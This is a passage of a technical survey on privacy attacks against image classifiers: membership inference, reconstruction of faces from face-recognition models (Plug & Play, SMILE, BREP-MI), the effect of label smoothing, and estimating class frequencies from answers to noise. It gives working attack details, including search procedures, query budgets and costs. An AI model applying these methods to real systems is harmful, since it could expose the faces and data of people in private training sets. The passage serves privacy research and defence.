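| CIFAR-100 | As in the original tests | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |

The leak shrank without a large loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy improved. The pretrained networks had a different architecture, so pretraining may not account for all of their advantage.

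On CIFAR-10, the average losses with the original training correspond to a typical probability for the right class of 0.997 on training images and 0.80 on test images. With less overfitting, these fell to 0.87 and 0.78, so confidence dropped much more on training images than on test images. Label smoothing seems to have had the opposite effect on the dog classifier.

Accuracy alone can miss this difference. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their ImageNet network, even though the CIFAR-10 networks had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues suggest using the loss ratio as a quick warning sign, but it is only a rough one, because LiRA found 4.5% of the members of an ordinary Purchase100 network with a ratio of just 1.7.

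Researchers often choose an attack's threshold using known members and non-members of the victim's training set, which a real attacker can't do. Jebreel and colleagues instead chose it from shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average precision was then 95% with the original training, 67% when overfitting was reduced, and 49% when pretraining was also used. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also notes that existing attacks can't guarantee what share of the examples they label as members will be non-members.

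The examples that look vulnerable also change when the owner retrains the model. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the less-overfitted CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Its ranking of images by vulnerability was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

Models that are not overfitted can still leak information about a small subset of their training examples, as Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*.

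The attacks may also come to require less computation. Most attackers would struggle to train hundreds of shadow models, but *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces them with extra queries to the victim model. The method uses the victim's outputs on inputs near the candidate to estimate what a model that never trained on the candidate would output. On three image datasets, this gave strong membership signals without training any additional models.

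## Recovering class appearance and class frequencies from confidence scores

An attacker may learn what members of a class look like by searching for inputs that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. In a face-recognition system where each class is a person, this could produce a recognisable picture of someone whose photographs were in the private training set. Overconfidence makes this harder, because many inputs that look nothing like the person get equally high confidence. The attacker might also use the classifier's outputs on noise to estimate how common each class was in the training data.

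### Inversion as a search

In model inversion, the attacker picks a class t and searches for the input x that minimises

−ln p(t | x)

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 2014 attack on linear regression. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended it to small neural networks and reconstructed low-resolution greyscale faces by following the gradient of the class's confidence.

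Searching for the inputs with the highest confidence reveals a class's appearance only if those inputs resemble the class. Struppek and colleagues report that changing pixels directly fails completely on modern deep networks. Hu and Pang minimised the same loss to get a face classified as an aeroplane, so without further constraints the search is likely to end on an input that fools the classifier without resembling the class. The attacker can't detect this from the score.

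High confidence also stops the search early. The gradient of the loss with respect to the target class's raw score is p − 1, where p is the classifier's confidence in that class. This is −0.5 when p is 0.5 but only −0.001 when p is 0.999. Once p is close to 1, each step of the search barely changes the image, whether or not it looks like the class.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) illustrate the problem in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* with three classes of points in a plane. They trained a small network on ordinary labels, then started from a point in one class and searched for a point that the network assigned to another class with 95% confidence. The search took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the right class, the network gave high confidence only to points near the training data.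 The search then took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 units from the nearest training point.

They also tried negative label smoothing, which uses the same formula with α below zero. For three classes and α = −0.3, the target is 1.2 for the right class and −0.1 for each of the others. No probabilities can match these targets, so training always rewards more confidence. With α = −0.05, the network became highly confident everywhere except near the boundaries between classes. The search finished in 53 steps, close to a boundary and far from any training point.

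### Searching among realistic faces

Like Hu and Pang's search, later attacks consider only images that a generator can produce, so every candidate is a face instead of static. The generator can learn what faces look like from public photographs, so its training data doesn't need to include the target person.

A generated face can look realistic without resembling the person it is meant to show, and this failure is harder to notice than an image that looks like static. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that the classifier assigns to the same person with confidence close to 1.0, although none shares that person's features.

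Their attack, Plug & Play, tries to filter out such results by checking whether the high confidence is stable. It generates 2,000 faces and keeps the 200 that the victim model scores highest for the target person. It then adjusts each face to raise its score, cropping the image at random at every step so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Finally, it takes 100 random crops of each adjusted face and keeps the 50 faces with the highest average confidence. For the three misleading faces, the average fell to nearly zero.

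The attack also replaces the usual loss with one that has a useful gradient near certainty. Let u be the raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and let v be a vector with 0.9999 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the Poincaré distance, a measure from curved geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The factor 1 − ‖v‖² is only 0.0002, so even a small difference between u and v gives a large distance.

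The next table shows how much each part contributes. The victim recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, a set of photographs of actors. A reconstruction counted as a success if a separate network, trained on the same photographs as the victim, identified it as the target person.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.0% |
| Without random cropping during the search | 92.5% |
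| Without choosing the starting faces | 90.3% |
| Without the final filter | 80.5% |
| With the usual cross-entropy loss | 76.0% |

The attack's success also depends on the generator's training images. Against a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with a generator trained on photographs and 37% with one trained on faces in works of art.

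Plug & Play needs the victim model's weights because it computes gradients through the model. Struppek and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because models get leaked and cloud providers can access the ones they host. But these success rates don't apply to an attacker who can only send queries.

### Whether the faces are the right ones

The usual success measure is also vulnerable to overconfidence, because it relies on another classifier to identify the reconstructions. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) selected faces from the Plug & Play attack that didn't look like the target person and ran them through the kind of classifier that researchers use for this evaluation. It classified 89.0% of them as the target. When they ran photographs of unrelated people through the same classifier, each paired with a random name from FaceScrub, its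 prediction matched the paired name for 0.94% of them.

The judge accepted 89% of the failed reconstructions; this figure doesn't measure how often reconstructions fail. An attack that produced only failures like these would still have a measured success rate of 89%. The comparison with unrelated people probably exaggerates how unusual the acceptances are, since a failed reconstruction may still have the target's hair or beard. Photographs of lookalikes would be a fairer control.

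The choice of judge can raise or lower the measured success rate. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary judge and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small harmful changes to its inputs. For an undefended FaceScrub classifier, the success rate was 82.3% with the ordinary judge and 46.3% with the adversarially trained one. For a classifier that had itself undergone strong adversarial training, the rates were 43.0% and 90.1%, respectively.

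They argue that robust classifiers rely more on visible facial features and therefore reveal more about faces. This fits the idea that inversion works better when meaningless patterns can't produce high confidence. But the robust judge may also give higher scores to reconstructions from a victim model trained the same way, and neither judge directly measures whether people would recognise the face.

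### How label smoothing changes the reconstructions

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting tested whether the pattern seen with points in a plane also holds for faces. They trained ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and CelebA using either ordinary labels, positive label smoothing (α = 0.1) or negative label smoothing (α = −0.05). They then ran the Plug & Play attack once against each classifier and collected 50 reconstructions per person.

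| Training | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub attack success | CelebA accuracy | CelebA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Positive smoothing also brought the reconstructed faces closer to the training photographs. On FaceScrub, the average distance, measured with a separate face-recognition network, fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Negative smoothing raised it to 1.23.

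Positive smoothing had a larger effect when the classifier was trained on few photographs of each person. With ten per person on FaceScrub, it raised the attack's success from 42.6% to 60.4%. However, it also raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.1% to 81.5%, and a classifier that recognises people better contains more information about them that an attack can extract.

A further experiment compared classifiers of similar accuracy by stopping some of the training early. On FaceScrub, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time with ordinary labels and 87.2% with positive smoothing, so the extra leak disappeared. On CelebA, positive smoothing still gave the attacker an advantage, at 76.6% compared with 69.4%, but that classifier was also nearly three percentage points more accurate. Better accuracy may therefore explain much of the leak, but it does not explain the benefit of negative smoothing,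 which kept the attack's success rate at 14.3% on FaceScrub and 26.4% on CelebA.

Calibration doesn't explain these results either, because positive and negative smoothing both made it worse but had opposite effects on the attacker. On CelebA, positive smoothing raised the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.45, and negative smoothing raised it to 0.22. The classifier trained with positive smoothing was right 95% of the time, so most of its calibration error must be underconfidence.

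### Whether negative smoothing removes the information

Negative smoothing might protect faces because the classifier holds less information about them, or because its gradients steer the search in the wrong direction. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting tested the search separately by starting it from the same faces for all three FaceScrub classifiers. Without the final filter, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time with ordinary labels, 85.4% with positive smoothing and 17.1% with negative smoothing. With negative smoothing, the gradient kept changing direction from one step to the next.

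An attacker can partly work around negative smoothing. Switching to the usual cross-entropy loss raised the attack's success rate from 14.3% to 23.6%. Smith and colleagues went further by using negatively smoothed targets in the attacker's loss and making the search steps ten times larger. With α = −0.05 and 530 classes, the target for the chosen person is about 1.05. At a confidence of 0.999, the gradient with respect to that person's score is about −0.051, roughly 50 times as strong as with ordinary cross-entropy.

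These two changes raised the attack's success from 10.5% to 69.2% on the FaceScrub classifier with negative smoothing. Much of the apparent protection had come from the attack's search failing. On CelebA, however, success rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while on an undefended classifier it rose from 45.9% to 69.5%. Either negative smoothing offers real protection on CelebA, or the two changes were not enough to overcome it.

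Like Plug & Play, these improved attacks need the weights.

### Inversion with only query access

Attackers without the weights have to estimate which changes will raise a class's confidence, and this used to take a very large number of queries. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number with an attack called SMILE. The attack sends 2,500 generated faces to the victim model and trains a local copy on the outputs, starting from a face-recognition network already trained on other people's faces. It then runs a gradient attack on the copy, which requires no queries to the victim. The resulting face is the starting point for a search on the victim, which uses another 1,000 queries per person and needs only the victim's confidence scores.

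The table compares SMILE with two earlier black-box attacks: a version of Mirror, which combines candidate faces and keeps the best ones, and RLB-MI, which uses reinforcement learning. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained on images of 8,631 people from VGGFace2 and a SphereFace network trained on images of 10,575 people from CASIA. The results are for the generator that generally worked better, and the ranges for SMILE cover different designs for the local copy.

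| Attack | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people | Success, VGGFace2 | Success, CASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, black-box | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 44.9% | 22.4% |
| RLB-MI | 80,000 | 4 million | 63.3% | 16.3% |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 52,500 | 68.7–74.1% | 38.4–58.5% |
| Plug & Play, with the weights | – | – | 98.0% | 59.2% |

Li and colleagues give a price of $0.001 per query for commercial face recognition. At that price, attacking one person would cost $3.50 with SMILE and $80 to $120 with the others.

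SMILE's lead in success rate is less certain than its reduction in queries. The percentages for the other attacks are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the tests covered only 49 people. With the other generator, SMILE's best result on the VGGFace2 classifier was 44.2%, compared with 42.9% for RLB-MI, a difference of less than one person. The judge also accepted some badly distorted RLB-MI images with high confidence, so RLB-MI's true success rate is probably lower than reported.

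Defences seem to hinder black-box attackers more than attackers who have the model's weights. Against VGGFace2 classifiers trained with very weak negative smoothing, the black-box attack SMILE succeeded 24% to 31% of the time, while Plug & Play, which uses the weights, succeeded 65% to 88% of the time.

Some attacks, such as BREP-MI, need only hard labels. BREP-MI estimates how far a generated face is from the victim's decision boundaries and moves it away from them. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting tested BREP-MI and RLB-MI on small CelebA images.

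| Training | RLB-MI, soft labels | BREP-MI, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Positive smoothing | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Negative smoothing | 19.0% | 48.7% |

Negative smoothing greatly weakened the attack that used confidence scores but made almost no difference to the one that used labels. A model's owner can't rely on misleading confidence to hide what the classes look like, because an attacker can also learn this from the boundaries between classes.

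### Estimating class frequencies from answers to noise

Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs drift towards the training class frequencies suggests another attack. An outsider could send n very unfamiliar inputs and average the probabilities that come back for each class:

estimate(k) = (1/n) × sum over the inputs of p(k | x)

If the drift were complete, an attacker could recover the class frequencies from the confidence scores for a single input. A lender's classifier, for example, might reveal what share of past borrowers had defaulted. This is an inference from the drift, not a result that Kang and colleagues report.

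One detail of their experiments supports it. They rotated pictures of the digit 6 and added noise to pictures of cars, and in both cases the average output moved towards the frequencies of all ten classes, although every input came from one class. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equal or nearly equal numbers of images per class, so these two tests can't distinguish a drift towards the class frequencies from a drift towards an even split. An outsider could learn about an unbalanced dataset only from the first kind of drift.

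The attacker's estimates can also be wrong if the classifier's answers drift only partway towards the class frequencies. Take the earlier example of a training set with 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses, and suppose each answer to noise is a mixture of 60% class frequencies and 40% some other response to the noise, which averages 0.1 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.8 for horse. The attacker would estimate 0.34 for cats, 0.22 for dogs and 0.44 for horses, so the rarest class would appear to be the most common. Sending more noise of the same kind would not correct the error, because it comes from how the classifier responds to that noise.

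The noise queries that Roberts and colleagues used to copy small classifiers give a rough test of whether counting top answers reveals class frequencies. Each digit makes up about 10% of MNIST, but 6 was the top answer for only 198 of 600,000 noise images, or 0.03%. An outsider who counted top answers would underestimate the frequency of 6 by a factor of about 300. In the clothing dataset, where all classes are equally common, sneaker was the top answer only 12 times, which is too low by a factor of 5,000.

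These counts don't rule out the attack, because it uses average probabilities. If the classifier gave one digit a probability of 0.109 on every noise image and each other digit 0.099, the favored digit would always be the top answer, but the averages would still be close to the true frequencies.

The averages would be badly wrong if the classifier were confident about noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise. If the classifier in the noise-query experiment had been equally confident, its average probability for the digit 6 could have been at most about 0.09, and only about 0.01 if the other nine digits had shared the remaining probability equally. The two experiments used different networks and noise, so the comparison shows only that the attack could plausibly fail.

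Realistic inputs don't make top-answer counts reliable either. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a VGGFace2 classifier, 65.9% of the 8,631 people were never the top answer, though all were in the training data. If every person had been equally likely to come up, about 10% would have been missed. Changing the photographs used to train the generator also changed which people came up most often, so the counts depended heavily on the queries.

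An attacker with soft labels could compare the averages for several kinds of unfamiliar input. If the averages disagreed, at least some would be wrong as estimates of class frequencies. Agreement would be more encouraging, but it could also mean that the owner had trained the classifier to assign equal confidence to every class on unfamiliar inputs, as in outlier exposure. The averages would then contain no information about class frequencies.

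Temperature scaling could also mislead the attacker. If a classifier's confidence scores on noise had settled at 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 would change them to 0.75 and 0.25. The attacker would still learn which class was more common, but would greatly overestimate the frequency of the rarer one. They could try to correct for this by training their own classifiers on data with known class frequencies and measuring their scores on the same noise, but they would need similar data and a good guess at how the owner had trained the victim.
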